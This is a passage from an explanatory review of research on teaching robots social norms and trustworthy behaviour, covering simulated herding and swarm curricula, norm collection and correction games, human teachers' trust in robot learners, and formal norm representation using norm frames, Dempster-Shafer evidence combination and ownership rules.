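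The two sets of lessons also differed in how the dog advanced. In the pushing lessons, the dog's results determined when the task got harder, whereas the dog learning to choose between collecting and driving went straight from the small field to the large one. This comparison doesn't show whether the gradual pace helped, because the tasks differed too, and dogs could learn to choose between collecting and driving well without a curriculum. A fairer test would teach the same task at both paces.

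*Learner-Centred, Teacher-Centred and Blended Curriculum Design in Swarm Systems* (2025), by Hussein, ElSawah and colleagues, is about how much a course should follow the learner and how much the expert. Gee and Abbass had described a learner-centred curriculum as one that designers fit to the particular learning algorithm. A teacher-centred one presumably starts from what the expert knows, and a blended one combines the two. The 2025 chapter presents case studies of all three and addresses the practical problem of getting the most out of experts' knowledge without overwhelming the experts, who on a hospital ward would be busy nurses.

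### Teaching a swarm to resist false reports

In the experiment closest to trustworthy behaviour, a swarm of robots explores a grid of black and white cells and has to decide which colour is more common. Each robot can see only the cell it occupies and can exchange opinions only with robots nearby.

Hussein, Elsawah and colleagues (2021), in *A machine education approach to swarm decision-making in best-of-n problems*, taught a swarm of robots to solve such problems and reported that it coped well with noise and with changes in its size. However, Wise, Hussein and El-Fiqi (2022), in *Developing Decentralised Resilience to Malicious Influence in Collective Perception Problem*, report that the earlier swarm's accuracy fell by 12.2% when 5% of its members were malicious, meaning they always broadcast the wrong answer.

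Wise and colleagues therefore designed a curriculum with an extra skill. A robot keeps a running estimate, γ, of what the swarm believes, where 1 means white and 0 means black. It updates the estimate with each opinion, Ω, that it receives:

new γ = 0.9 × old γ + 0.1 × Ω

If γ is 0.8 and a malicious neighbour reports black, γ drops to 0.72, so the robot still favours white. It would take five false reports in a row to push γ below 0.5. In the extra lesson, the robot learnt to change these weights itself, so that correct opinions counted for more and false ones for less. A simulated teacher with access to the right answer rewarded it for doing so.

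The researchers taught each skill by reinforcement learning and compared it with a simple rule that they had written by hand. The results for the first three skills were:

| Skill | Measure | Learnt | Hand-written | Used in the final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving among other robots | new cells visited per minute | 41.9 | 41.1 | hand-written |
| Choosing whether to look or broadcast | correct choices | 83% | 76% | learnt |
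| Deciding when to commit to an answer | robots that committed to the right colour | 50% | 98% | hand-written |

With only two colours to choose from, 50% is no better than chance. The reward function should have discouraged guessing, since a robot gained 100 points for committing to the right answer and lost 400 for the wrong one, an average loss of 150 points at even odds. Despite the heavy penalty for mistakes, the trained robots committed after about 19 seconds of simulated time, whereas those with the hand-written rule waited nearly two minutes.

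The robots did better at weighting opinions. At the standard setting, their weights differed from the ideal by 0.05 on average, where the worst possible score was 0.2. But Wise and colleagues replaced this skill as well, with two formulas that needed less computing power, so the final test did not include the resistance to malicious influence that the robots had been taught.

In the final test, Wise and colleagues raised the malicious share of the swarm from 0% to 90%, but accuracy fell by only 13.1% with fixed weights and 14.7% with one of the new formulas. The difference between the two methods was not significant. Accuracy probably fell so little because the malicious robots had little influence on the honest ones, which is a weakness of the test. The researchers point out that the malicious robots all started next to one another, and that the swarm decided so quickly that the two groups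 barely met. They also suggest that averaging many opinions already gives some protection.

With no liars in the swarm, the robots chose the right colour 99.7% of the time in about five minutes, while the 2021 swarm took 23 minutes to reach 98.2%. Wise and colleagues count this as a success for machine education, though they warn that the two swarms ran in different simulators. Most of the newer swarm's skills were also hand-written. The curriculum helped indirectly, because the researchers wrote the rule for moving around after watching what trained robots did. Designing a course may be a good way for engineers to discover which rules they need, even if the robots don't then take the course.

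Discussing possible benefits, Wise and colleagues write that, given such resilience, "one can trust these swarms" with high-risk tasks. The results do not support that much confidence. They concern whether a robot can avoid being misled, which is part of knowing when to trust others. Nobody in the experiment had to rely on the robot, so the results do not show whether people can.

### From sheep to norms

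Simulated sheep herding is a reasonable place to start, because mistakes in a simulator harm nobody and a course that cannot teach a machine to herd is unlikely to teach one to respect privacy. The experiments show that people can divide a task into skills, teach those skills separately and sometimes find out why a lesson failed.

But herding has a goal that anyone can check. In the 2022 experiment, the dog succeeds if every sheep is inside a circle when time runs out, and the rest of its reward function serves that result. The penalty that Clayton and Abbass set for disturbing sheep too early looks a little like good manners, but it has a practical purpose, because startled sheep scatter. Their success rates do not measure how much the dog disturbed the flock. Hussein and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that robot dogs could spare sheep stress, but they measured success and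 time.

A norm also needs a community whose members make demands of one another, and the simulated sheep make none. In the swarm, a robot gains one point for broadcasting the correct colour and loses two for broadcasting the wrong one. This scoring teaches accuracy rather than honesty, because a robot that was sincerely mistaken would lose the same two points as one that lied, and the robots never have anything to gain by lying.

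Herding can reward the opposite of what an ethics teacher wants. The hand-written rule requires the dog to gather all the sheep before driving them. The dogs that learnt by reinforcement sometimes drove a cluster straight to the goal when it was close by, without gathering the rest. Hussein and colleagues rightly present this flexibility as an advantage, since the rule existed only to get the sheep home. But if a robot skipped a rule such as "knock before entering" whenever that was quicker, this flexibility would be the fault that the training was meant to prevent.

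The announcement that promised ethical robots in 2021 therefore went well beyond what the tests have shown. The four researchers who wrote the 2022 sheepdog paper also wrote the symbiomemesis paper. They were careful to note that they were using "curriculum" in the narrower sense common in machine learning, and that in education the word covers a more comprehensive process.

McCall's thesis addressed that broader process. It combined participatory design with futures studies, which explores how a field might develop, to plan courses for both the people and the machines in a shepherding team. The courses have not been tried, so the thesis provides no evidence about how a graduate would behave.

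The existing simulators could be used for a modest test of a norm. Suppose farmers forbid the dog to go within two metres of a lame sheep, even when obeying makes the job slower. The lame sheep could always be at the edge of a small flock during the lessons, then in the middle of a large one for the examination, where the quickest route passes beside it. The examiner would count violations separately from successful herding, so a dog that brought home 96% of its flocks could still fail for going too close to the lame sheep.

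## How do people choose norms for a robot and teach them?

In the lame-sheep test, the farmers would hand the researchers a finished norm. On a hospital ward, somebody has to find the norms first, and the people who know them best have mostly never written them down. Malle and colleagues propose a method with four stages:

1. Identify the norms. Researchers settle which community the robot will join and what its job will be, then collect the norms that people there apply in each relevant context. The result is a "Starting Norm Base".
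2. Implement the norms in a program that plans actions but has no body yet.
3. Evaluate the program in a norm-learning game, where people from the community correct the actions it proposes. Their corrections turn the starting list into a "Refined Norm Base".
4. Repeat the implementation and evaluation while adding abilities, such as recognising a room from a photograph, until the robot is reliable enough for a real ward.

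They report experiments on the first stage only, and write that a full test of the model is yet to come.

### Collecting the norms

Malle and colleagues asked 80 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to list the norms for places shown in pictures, such as a library, a restaurant and a beach. Some participants typed what one is "supposed to do here" and the others typed what one is "not allowed to do here". Each person saw four of the eight scenes and had up to 60 seconds for each. Two research assistants then grouped answers that meant the same thing, such as "read" and "read books".

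People listed between 3.7 and 7.4 norms per scene on average, with about 1.5 fewer prohibitions than prescriptions. They agreed strongly only on the most obvious norms. On average, 77% of people named the most common prescription for a scene, but only about one in six named the tenth most common. If the 80 participants were split evenly between the two questions, about 20 people answered each question for each scene, so only about three of them may have named the tenth norm.

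The researchers then checked whether the ten most common norms for each scene were also in the top ten for other scenes.

| | Prescriptions | Prohibitions |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ten norms across the eight scenes | 80 | 80 |
| Norms that appeared for one scene only | 70 (87.5%) | 37 (46%) |
| Average number of other scenes that shared a norm | 0.125 | 1.05 |

Few of the things people are supposed to do in a library are also expected on a beach, but a fair number of prohibitions apply in both.

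In a separate yes-or-no task, 100 people looked at four scenes and judged 14 actions for each, seven from that scene's own list and seven from the lists for other scenes. People accepted the scene's own prescriptions more than 90% of the time and those from other scenes about half the time. For prohibitions, the average acceptance rates all lay between 70% and 82%, and were only slightly higher for the scene's own. People also recognised a scene's own prescriptions fastest, in roughly 1.1 seconds, but recognised its own prohibitions no faster than those from other scenes.

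Malle and colleagues conclude that consensus was high throughout this task. That is true of a scene's own prescriptions, but participants split evenly over the foreign ones, which is the lowest agreement possible on a yes-or-no question. The foreign prohibitions are harder to interpret, because a ban on smoking may apply in both a library and a boardroom even if only one group of participants thought to mention it. A questionnaire like this will probably include too many norms, while free listing misses those that nobody thinks of within a minute, so a designer would do well to use both.

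This suggests a syllabus with separate lessons on the prescriptions for each place, such as the corridor, the nurses' station and the patient's room. One general lesson could cover many prohibitions, followed by lessons on exceptions. Malle and colleagues add that a robot must know the prescriptions for any context it enters, because those are the norms people there will immediately think of and expect it to follow.

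Prohibitions will probably take more work to collect. People list fewer of them, and Malle and colleagues expect human teachers to volunteer fewer too. A robot can't easily learn them by watching, because it will rarely see anyone break one on a ward where people behave well. Yet a missing prohibition can do more harm. A robot is dangerous if it hasn't learnt to withhold water before an operation, but only a bit less useful if it hasn't learnt to offer patients water.

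Pictures alone are also unlikely to reveal norms that matter mainly for robots. The scenes showed a person in a role, such as a waitress in a restaurant, so the answers were norms for people. People asked about a human nurse wouldn't think to list a ban on filming every room she enters, because nurses don't do that. For a robot with cameras, this ban may be one of the norms that patients care about most. For a nursing robot, Malle and colleagues would supplement the pictures with training materials, hospital manuals and interviews with the people involved, and they expect the first list to be incomplete.

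### Correcting the list in a game

In the second stage, the program stores each norm as a link from a context to an action, along with its deontic force (whether the action is required, permitted or forbidden). It treats most of the robot's possible actions as irrelevant in any one context, which keeps the list of norms for a room short.

Malle and colleagues also treat efficiency as a norm, with a force of perhaps 0.3. This puts the robot's goals and its social norms on the same scale, and people from the community can say how much each matters. The planner looks for the course of action that violates norms least. It gives no credit for compliance, because otherwise the robot could gain unlimited credit for things like not crashing into furniture.

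Suppose the penalties for breaking norms add up. The ward's prohibition on entering unannounced has a force of −0.8, so walking straight in carries a penalty of 0.8. Knocking and waiting breaks only the efficiency norm, which carries a penalty of 0.3, so the robot knocks. If it hears the patient fall, a norm to help at once also applies, with a force of, say, 0.95. The penalty for waiting rises to 1.25, while the penalty for walking in is still 0.8, so the robot goes in.

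But simply adding up the forces can let several weak norms outweigh a strong one. If two more norms with a force of 0.3 favoured speed, such as keeping the corridor clear and finishing the round before visiting hours, waiting outside an ordinary room would violate three norms with a combined force of 0.9. The robot would then barge in on a patient for three minor conveniences. A designer has to decide whether to ever allow this, and the people who supplied the forces weren't asked about it because they considered each norm separately.

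People teaching a robot norms would not have to give each norm's strength as a number. Malle's *Graded Representations of Norm Strength* reports four studies in which people consistently agreed on how to order expressions such as "frowned upon", "unacceptable" and "forbidden" by strength. A nurse could choose the word, and the program could look up its value.

The game itself starts out as text. A teacher tells the robot that it is at the front desk and that the supervising nurse wants it to take Ms Jones her medication. The robot proposes a series of actions, and the teacher corrects them. Malle and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mistake, each of which needs a different correction:

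| Mistake | Example | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong context | the robot plans for a patient who is alone, but a visitor is there | name the context and point out the features that identify it |
| Missing norm | it collects pain medication without asking | add the norm of getting the chief physician's permission |
| Wrong force | it puts going through an open door ahead of announcing itself | say which of the two matters more |

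If a teacher said only "wrong", the robot would have to guess which of these to fix. The text version therefore gives teachers a few specific types of feedback, such as adding a norm or changing the force of an existing one. A planned virtual-reality version would let people watch a simulated robot move through hospital corridors and correct it in ordinary language.

Because no real patient is present, the robot can propose actions that no ward would allow and learn that they are forbidden. The program can also compare all its teachers' corrections, point out conflicts and ask for clarification. For example, if the day staff want the robot to announce itself loudly and the night staff want it to whisper, this process should reveal that "at night" is a separate context.

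The game works well as formative assessment during a course but is less useful for the final examination. Malle and colleagues would let the robot onto the ward once evaluations show that it reliably obeys norms and that users find it trustworthy, but they do not specify a pass mark.

### Telling and grading

Most people don't pick the best possible lessons, although the mathematics of machine teaching assumes a teacher who does. Cakmak and Thomaz compared people who taught a robot a concept against a theoretically optimal teacher, and the people fell short in several respects. People could teach much faster when the researchers encouraged them to use the optimal strategy, although some parts of it came more naturally than others. So it may be worth showing the nurses how to teach before they train the robot. But a concept has correct examples, and it is less clear what the optimal way to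 teach tact would be.

In Vivienne Chi and Bertram Malle's *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot norms for behaving appropriately in a healthcare setting. They could either instruct the robot or evaluate the action it proposed. For instance, a teacher might tell the robot to knock, or wait for it to propose opening the door and then mark that as inappropriate. Most participants (89.5%) used both methods.

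That figure is less impressive if it includes everyone who used each method at least once, since the experiment offered only those two. It also doesn't show how often people would choose to demonstrate the behaviour themselves. The more informative finding is that people adapted their method to the difficulty of the task, the robot's latest action and the evidence they had built up about its progress. Chi and Malle's poster *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies* (2023) adds the teacher's emerging trust in the robot to these influences. *Norm Learning with Reward Models from Instructive and Evaluative Feedback* (2022) had already reported that people chose between the methods according to how expert the robot seemed and how well it was learning.

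According to *On the Effect of Robot Errors on Human Teaching Dynamics* (2024), systems that learn from people usually accept only one type of feedback or treat variation in it as noise, and may lose valuable information as a result. For example, a robot that registers only a nurse's grades misses when she switches between explaining and grading. If she stops explaining and starts grading, she may well believe that the robot has understood the rule, and if she goes back to explaining, something has probably gone wrong.

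Instruction and evaluation also suit different norms. A teacher can tell a robot in one sentence never to give a patient water before an operation, but a teacher who only evaluates can't convey this until the robot proposes doing it. Evaluation is more useful for things that people can recognise more easily than describe, such as whether an announcement sounds brusque. It is also simple enough for children. *Robots and Children that Learn Together* (2025), by Imène Tarakli and colleagues, describes a robot that children teach by telling it whether its answers are right, though they teach it schoolwork rather than norms.

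### Teaching a robot in a primary school

In two primary schools in Plymouth, England, Senft, Lemaignan and colleagues (2019) placed a small humanoid robot across a touchscreen from a child who was playing a game about food chains. As the child played, an adult taught the robot how to help, as described in *Teaching robots social autonomy from in situ human guidance*.

The researchers call their method SPARC, for "supervised progressively autonomous robot competencies". The robot starts with no behaviour. The teacher selects its actions on a tablet, and a program learns from her choices and begins to suggest actions. She can confirm a suggestion, replace it or tell the robot to wait. If she does nothing, the robot carries out the suggested action after a short delay.

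Senft and colleagues prefer supervised practice to simulation because simulators fail to capture how complex and unpredictable people are. The norm-learning game is based instead on the view that a robot should make its early mistakes where they can't hurt anyone. A hospital could reasonably use the game to teach prohibitions, where one mistake may do serious harm, and supervised practice to teach matters such as timing, which are difficult to simulate.

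The study involved 75 children aged eight to ten, in three groups of 25. The first group had a passive robot that explained the game and then offered no help. The second had the robot while the teacher was training it, and the third had the trained robot acting alone. Training took a little over three hours in total. The program chose among 655 possible actions using 210 measurements, such as the distances between animals on the screen.

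The trained robot used only actions that the teacher had demonstrated, though in different proportions. For each type of action, the researchers found no difference between the robot and the teacher in how long they waited after the child last fed an animal. Children with either active robot discovered more correct pairings of animal and food than those with the passive robot, but gains on the knowledge tests did not differ meaningfully between the three groups. As a share of the most a child could have improved, the average gain was 0.12 with the passive robot, 0.11 with the supervised one and 0.14 with the one acting alone.

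The robot regularly did five things. It congratulated and encouraged the child, which is social behaviour in the everyday sense. It also moved an animal towards its food as a hint, drew attention to something on the screen and repeated the rules, which are only teaching techniques. Senft and colleagues also count timing as social behaviour, which seems fair, since praise is odd when it comes half a minute late.

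But this does not amount to learning a norm. The program picked up regularities in one teacher's choices, without any indication of which ones other people would insist on. When she replaced a suggestion, the program learnt only from the action she chose instead. This is a poor way to teach a prohibition, because the program kept no record that the rejected action had been wrong. The researchers also acknowledge that a hand-written or even a random policy might have done as well, because they compared the learnt behaviour only with a robot that did nothing.

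The researchers expected the teacher to accept more suggestions and intervene less as the robot improved, but the numbers of accepted suggestions, rejected suggestions and actions she started herself stayed roughly constant over the 25 sessions. She still reported that the work became easier. Judging by her diary, the robot made suggestions too often, sometimes without leaving her time to judge them, and in an early session she cancelled all of them to be safe.

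Counting silence as consent is a concern because a nurse who is busy with another patient would approve whatever the robot suggested. Requiring explicit approval for any action that a strong prohibition might cover would be safer, though it would mean more interruptions.

### Do teachers trust their own pupil too much?

After many sessions, the Plymouth teacher still tended to block the robot's suggestions even when they were valid. If anything, she trusted it too little. But she is a single case, and an experiment with random assignment suggests the opposite.

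In *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, Chi and Malle (2024) had some participants teach a virtual healthcare robot interactively and others supervise it. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making many mistakes to making almost none. The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' after the early mistakes. The teachers also came to trust the robot more on additional tasks and gave themselves more credit for its improvement. These differences held even when the robot learnt slowly.

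The researchers controlled how well the robot performed, so the teachers' lessons presumably had little or no effect on its progress, whatever the teachers believed. Their greater trust therefore seems to have come from the experience of teaching rather than from better performance. This may have done no harm on the tasks the robot had practised, because by the end it deserved a good deal of trust, and the supervisors may have been too cautious. The teachers' trust in the robot on additional tasks is more worrying. A nurse who has spent a week teaching a robot to deliver medicine may feel confident about letting it help patients out of bed, although her lessons gave her no reason to be.

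In a controlled study, Tarakli (2025, *Teachable Robots for Education*) varied how involved people were in teaching a robot. More involvement made people feel they had invested more of themselves, but it did not affect their trust. Trust depended on people's own dispositions and on how they perceived the robot.

The two studies may be compatible. Chi and Malle's robot made many mistakes at first and then improved almost to perfection, so teachers could take credit for its success. Tarakli used a working reinforcement learning model, and a robot that actually learns from feedback may not improve as much. If that explains the difference, teaching raises trust mainly when the robot appears to learn well. But this is a guess, and the studies differed in other ways.

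In *Exploring Human Teachers' Interpretations of Trainee Robots' Nonverbal Behaviour and Errors*, a University of Waterloo study, 173 people rated the seriousness of a robot's errors in preparing food, and 139 others then taught trainee robots. The teachers' opinions of the robots improved as the robots did. Bigger errors damaged trust more, but even a small one could damage it significantly, depending partly on the teacher's personality.

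In *Human Perceptions of Task Load and Trust*, Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues had 60 people each teach a robot to recognise objects over five sessions. Participants' trust fell over the sessions when the robot forgot objects it had learnt earlier. Calibrated trust should fall in this case, but people can more easily notice that a robot no longer recognises a cup than that it misunderstands privacy.

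So the danger probably lies mostly in what the teacher has not seen. In *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction*, Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues (2023) describe a gap between what a robot has learnt and what its teacher thinks it has learnt. Repeated trials reveal only part of the robot's learning. The researchers survey ways to narrow the gap, such as having the robot ask questions that reveal what it is unsure about or display which features of a situation drive its choices. They find that such systems can improve teaching and increase trust, but more trust is desirable only if the robot is trustworthy.

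Researchers could measure whether teachers trust the robot too much by asking each teacher, after the lessons, to predict which of 20 new situations it would handle properly, and then testing the robot in all of them. A teacher who predicts 18 successes when the robot manages 11 trusts it too much. Until somebody has done this for norms, a hospital should probably not let the person who taught the robot decide whether it has passed.

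### Whose norms?

All of this assumes the community knows what it wants to teach, but the definition of a norm doesn't specify how many members must demand the behaviour and follow it.

Ten nurses might disagree about whether a robot should call patients by their first names. Six strongly favour it, with a force of 0.8, and four object almost as strongly, with a force of −0.7. The average is 0.2, so the program would record a mild suggestion, a view that none of them holds. Storing a range instead would show that the question is unsettled, but the same range could also describe ten nurses who are all unsure, and the robot should handle shared uncertainty differently from a dispute.

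The definition offers a better tool because it ties every norm to a particular community. The program could store one norm for patients who like first names and another for those who don't, then ask each patient which they prefer. This works for forms of address because the robot can treat each patient differently, but it won't work when a choice affects everyone in the room, such as whether the robot may discuss a patient's medicine while relatives are listening. In some families, relatives expect to hear first, while other families would consider that a betrayal.

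Cultural differences are also easy to overlook, because people seldom notice their own norms until somebody breaks them. If the staff who write the list share a background, they may agree on nearly everything and still choose norms that offend many of their patients. High consensus in a norm-detection task would not reveal this problem. When 92% of participants accept a norm, the other 8% may have pressed the wrong key or may all belong to the same minority.

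The problem remains whoever writes the list. If experts write it, the robot may impose their idea of what is good for patients, for example by nagging a woman about the biscuits her family brought her. If everyone votes, 51% can bind the other 49%, and majorities have supported terrible norms, including racial segregation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes how people who learn a norm also pressure those who break it, which helps keep the norm in place. This pressure can sustain an unjust norm as easily as a useful one.

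A vote may not even show what the majority wants. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that many college students disliked heavy drinking but went along with it because they wrongly believed their classmates approved. Nurses could likewise endorse a norm, such as never questioning a doctor in front of a robot, because each thinks the others support it. Researchers could check for this by privately asking each nurse what the robot should do and how she thinks her colleagues would answer. A large difference between the two sets of answers would be a reason to keep the norm off the list until the staff have discussed it.

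A robot could also entrench such a norm by following it. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people, in which learning how common a behaviour is changed people's views of what one ought to do. The studies did not test robots, so it is uncertain whether people would treat a robot's conduct as evidence of what is common. If they do, a hospital with forty identical robots could make a fading custom look universal.

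Customs fade, so a robot that never updates its first list of norms will eventually be out of date. In *Norm learning, teaching, and change*, Malle and Chi (2024) describe a person's representation of a norm in terms of six properties, including deontic force and prevalence, and ask which of these change. A robot that tracked these properties separately could update one without changing the others.

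Defenders of norm learning have a good reply to much of this criticism. Malle and colleagues treat their list of a community's norms as a starting point that feedback keeps changing, even after the robot is at work. They also suggest that the game may lead people to notice and discuss biases and contradictions in their own norms. Leaving out the list would not make a robot neutral, because it would still greet patients in some way and give priority to someone. Its manufacturer would have made those choices where no nurse or patient could see them, whereas a written list lets people object.

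This reply answers the objections about paternalism and obsolescence better than the one about unfair norms with broad support. Feedback from a community will not correct a prejudice that most of its members share, and the game can expose a contradiction only if somebody dissents. An unjust norm can also score highly on both demand and prevalence. The selection therefore needs a standard from outside the survey, such as the law, patients' rights or a professional code. Hospital manuals would supply part of that standard, but somebody must also have the authority to apply it. The ward could let a patients' representative remove a norm from the list, even if most of the staff had endorsed it.

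## How does a spoken rule become a norm the robot can reason with?

A patients' representative can remove a norm from the list only if the robot stores it as a separate entry that people can find and read. *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings* (Olson and Forbus, 2021) describes a program that turns everyday sentences into such entries, so that people who are not AI experts can teach it. The program reads typed text, so a robot on a ward would also need speech recognition for a nurse to teach it by talking.

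### From a sentence to a norm frame

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Do not eat on the bus." The program deals with it in four steps:

1. A parser matches the words to concepts in a large knowledge base called NextKB. It produces a set of logical statements: there is an action, the action is eating, it happens in a place, the place is a bus, and all of this is negated.
2. A set of rules works out what the speaker is doing, which could be telling people how to behave, reporting how they behave, or neither. A negated command counts as a prohibition.
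3. The program fills in a "norm frame", a record with four slots. The context is a bus, the behaviour is eating and the evaluation is "impermissible". The last slot, prevalence, stays empty because the sentence doesn't mention how often people eat on buses.
4. The program looks for an existing frame with the same context and behaviour. If it finds one, it adds the sentence to that frame as evidence. Otherwise it stores a new frame.

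The second step also helps with ambiguous words. In "You can run in the park", the parser can't determine whether "run" refers to a person running or water running from a tap. "You can" is probably followed by something people do, so the program discards the water meaning.

The evaluation slot has three basic values: obligatory for "should", "must" and plain commands, optional for "can" and "may", and impermissible for "should not", "cannot" and "do not". The program also uses "permissible" for behaviour that is either obligatory or optional. Olson and Forbus read "may" as optional because a speaker who meant "must" would have said so. That seems right for eating on buses, but when a senior nurse says "you may take Ms Jones her tablets now", she probably isn't leaving the choice to the robot.

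The evaluation slot doesn't record how strongly a norm binds, so "do not hum in the corridor" and "do not give water before an operation" would both be recorded simply as impermissible.

Prevalence has its own slot because some behaviour, such as cheating, is common even though most people condemn it. In the frame for cheating, "People often cheat" fills the prevalence slot and "You should not cheat" fills the evaluation slot. Under the definition Malle's group uses, an instruction that too few people follow is not a norm, but Olson and Forbus don't require the evaluation to match the prevalence. Their program could therefore record that knocking is obligatory even on a ward where half the staff have stopped doing it.

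Olson and Forbus tested the program on 235 sentences. A hundred of them stated a norm, half as instructions and half as reports of what people do. The researchers wrote some of these norms and simplified others from etiquette books and websites. The remaining 135 sentences came from simplified Wikipedia articles or were meant to trick the program, such as "Karli yelled in the library", which mentions a behaviour and a place but doesn't state a norm. The program built a frame for all 100 norms and wrongly built one for four of the other sentences, giving it an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 0.98. It then correctly answered all 94 questions about what it had learnt, such as how often people sing at recitals.

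These scores show that the program can store simple sentences and retrieve them, but they give little evidence of how it would handle a tired nurse's phrasing. The questions came in two fixed forms and asked only for what the sentences had stated. The researchers also made sure that the sentences included every pattern of wording for obligation and frequency that the program knew.

### Combining what several teachers say

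Teachers will contradict one another, and some will be unsure. Olson and Forbus handle this with Dempster-Shafer theory, a method of combining evidence that can represent ignorance directly. It lets a robot that knows nothing about three possible answers assign its belief to the whole set without dividing it among them. In ordinary probability, the robot would typically give each answer a third, just as it would if the evidence for all three were evenly balanced.

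The amount assigned to a set is called its mass, m, and all the masses add up to 1. Two numbers then describe the support for any answer or set of answers, A:

Bel(A) = the sum of m(B) over every set B contained in A

Pl(A) = 1 − Bel(not A)

Belief (Bel) measures the evidence that directly supports A. Plausibility (Pl) measures all the evidence that doesn't contradict A. A robot that has heard nothing has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1 for every answer.

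Suppose that two people teach a hospital robot whether it may open a patient's curtains in the morning. (This case is invented.) The first says no, and the robot gives 0.8 to "impermissible" and 0.2 to "unknown", the set of all three answers. The second says yes less confidently, so the robot gives 0.6 to "permissible" and 0.4 to "unknown". To combine them, the robot multiplies each mass from one teacher by each mass from the other:

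| | Second teacher: permissible (0.6) | Second teacher: unknown (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| First teacher: impermissible (0.8) | contradiction: 0.48 | impermissible: 0.32 |
| First teacher: unknown (0.2) | permissible: 0.12 | unknown: 0.08 |

The contradictory part, K, is 0.48. Dempster's rule of combination discards it and divides the remaining masses by 1 − K, or 0.52, so that they add to 1 again. "Impermissible" gets 0.62, "permissible" 0.23 and "unknown" 0.15. The belief that opening the curtains is impermissible is therefore 0.62, and its plausibility is 0.77, because the unknown mass might also support it.

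Olson and Forbus's program accepts an answer only if the midpoint between the answer's belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here the midpoint is 0.69, so the robot would not reach an answer and should ask somebody else. These numbers measure how sure the robot is that something is forbidden, not how strongly people forbid it.

The program gives every sentence the same weight, with 0.9 for what the sentence states and 0.1 for "unknown". In one of the paper's examples, a driver and a sign both permit eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger says you should eat. The program assigns a belief of about 0.47 to both "optional" and "impermissible", and almost none to "unknown". It can therefore distinguish evenly divided evidence from a lack of evidence, which a simple range of values for a norm's force cannot do.

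It does much worse when the dispute is uneven. Suppose six nurses tell the robot it should call patients by their first names and four say it should not. The same calculation then gives a belief of about 0.99 that first names are obligatory. A lead of one sentence is always enough to pass the 0.9 threshold, even if 51 people say one thing and 50 say the opposite.

The rule suits independent witnesses to a single fact, such as several sensors that detect the same obstacle. If most of them agree, the others are probably faulty. Disagreement among the four nurses doesn't show that any of them is wrong, because there may be no single fact at issue. The high value of K, 0.9999 in this case, is a warning sign, but the rule removes it by rescaling the result. A designer could have the robot keep K and ask for help whenever it is high. The designer could also have the robot record who holds each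 view. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2024) define a norm as belonging to a particular person, as in "Leo believes cooking in the morning is impermissible", so two people's norms can differ without either being an error.

### Learning what belongs to whom

Some rules depend on facts that the robot can't see. A robot that clears bedside tables should throw away a used napkin, but not one in which a patient has wrapped his dentures. Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, taught a Baxter robot norms about other people's property. One of its rules was:

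forbid trash if ownedBy any

The rule means that the robot must not throw away anything that somebody owns. Every rule is a prohibition, and the robot may do anything that no rule forbids. If the robot is 75% sure that a wallet belongs to someone, the rule applies with a strength of 0.75. The user sets how strongly a rule must apply before the robot has to obey it.

People can teach the robot by stating a rule or by correcting it about a single object. The program looks for a general rule in the corrections. It begins with a ban on the action for all objects, then adds conditions such as owner, colour or position until the ban covers few of the objects that people have allowed. If a person states a rule that conflicts with earlier corrections, the program narrows the rule to fit them. Tan and colleagues reason that someone who says "Don't touch my stuff!" may only mean "while I'm using it".

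The robot can also reason backwards from a rule to an owner, using Bayes' theorem:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose the robot may not throw away patients' belongings or anything made of glass. It estimates a 40% chance that a cup belongs to a patient and a 25% chance that it is glass, whoever owns it. The robot then calculates the chance that throwing the cup away is forbidden as 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55, or 55%. If a nurse says "not that one", the chance that the cup belongs to a patient rises to 0.4 / 0.55, or about 73%.

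But the nurse may have had a reason that none of the robot's rules covers. Tan and colleagues' program looks for new rules if more than 10% of the corrections conflict with what the current rules predict. Otherwise, it keeps its rules and revises its record of who owns what.

In a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three owners, the program had to learn three rules: never throw away anything owned, never pick up one particular person's blocks, and never collect red ones. With complete ownership information and corrections on every block, its rules were right about what was allowed 99.5% of the time. With uncertain ownership and corrections on a quarter of the blocks, they were right 76% of the time, compared with 58% for a program that assumed everything was allowed. In a separate test, the robot had to throw away every block it was allowed to. It averaged 6.3 mistakes over the 20 blocks,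 and would have made 15 without any learning.

Six mistakes are acceptable with blocks, but not with dentures. Tan and colleagues also found that when information was scarce or unreliable, the learnt rules often differed considerably in meaning from the real ones. For example, a robot might learn never to throw away anything on the left side of the table because one person's things happened to be there. Using that rule, it could judge most cases correctly until somebody moved the things. A person who read the rule would see the problem at once and could state the right one.

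### Asking what is allowed in each room

A robot could also ask about the norms when it enters an unfamiliar place. Ayub and Wagner (2020), in *What am I allowed to do here?*, tried this with Pepper, a humanoid robot, in two each of the bathrooms, classrooms, libraries, offices and kitchens on the Penn State campus. An experimenter drove the robot to each room, where it turned its head to film and guessed what kind of room it was. The experimenter then typed in the right answer. Pepper recognised four of the five new kinds of room as new, and correctly named four of the five rooms whose kind it had already seen.

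Pepper next asked up to three randomly chosen yes-or-no questions about whether it was permitted to do things like talk loudly, watch or walk around. It recorded a "yes" as [1, 1] and a "no" as [0, 0], where the two numbers are the belief and plausibility that the action is permitted. The experimenter said that talking quietly was not permitted in the first library but was permitted in the second, so Pepper changed its record for talking quietly in libraries from [0, 0] to [0, 0.5].

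This result is odd because one of the two answers was "yes", yet the belief in permission is still zero. It comes from treating a single answer as certain. If two certain answers contradict each other, Dempster's rule can't combine them, because K is then 1 and the rule would divide by zero. Olson and Forbus avoid this by always leaving 0.1 for "unknown".

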